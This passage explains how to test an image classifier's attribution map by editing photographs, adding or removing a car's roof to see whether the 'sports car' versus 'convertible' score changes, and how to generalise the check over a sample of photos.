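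The user can also run the test in reverse, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the Ferrari, and add a hard roof to a photograph of a convertible. If the difference rises from −2.5 to 1.5, the roof can produce the answer "sports car" as well as prevent the answer "convertible".

So far the result concerns two photographs. To draw a conclusion about sports cars in general, the user would repeat the roof and door edits on a random sample that includes other colours and viewing angles. If the roof edit has the larger effect in 45 of 50 photographs, the user can say that the network usually relies on the roof to tell these two classes apart, and should check what it used in the other five.

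If removing the roof had lowered the difference by only 0.2, the user would have to give up the hypothesis, but the map would not necessarily be wrong. It describes how the output responds to slight changes on the way from black to the photograph. It is not meant to predict the effect of a large change such as replacing the roof.
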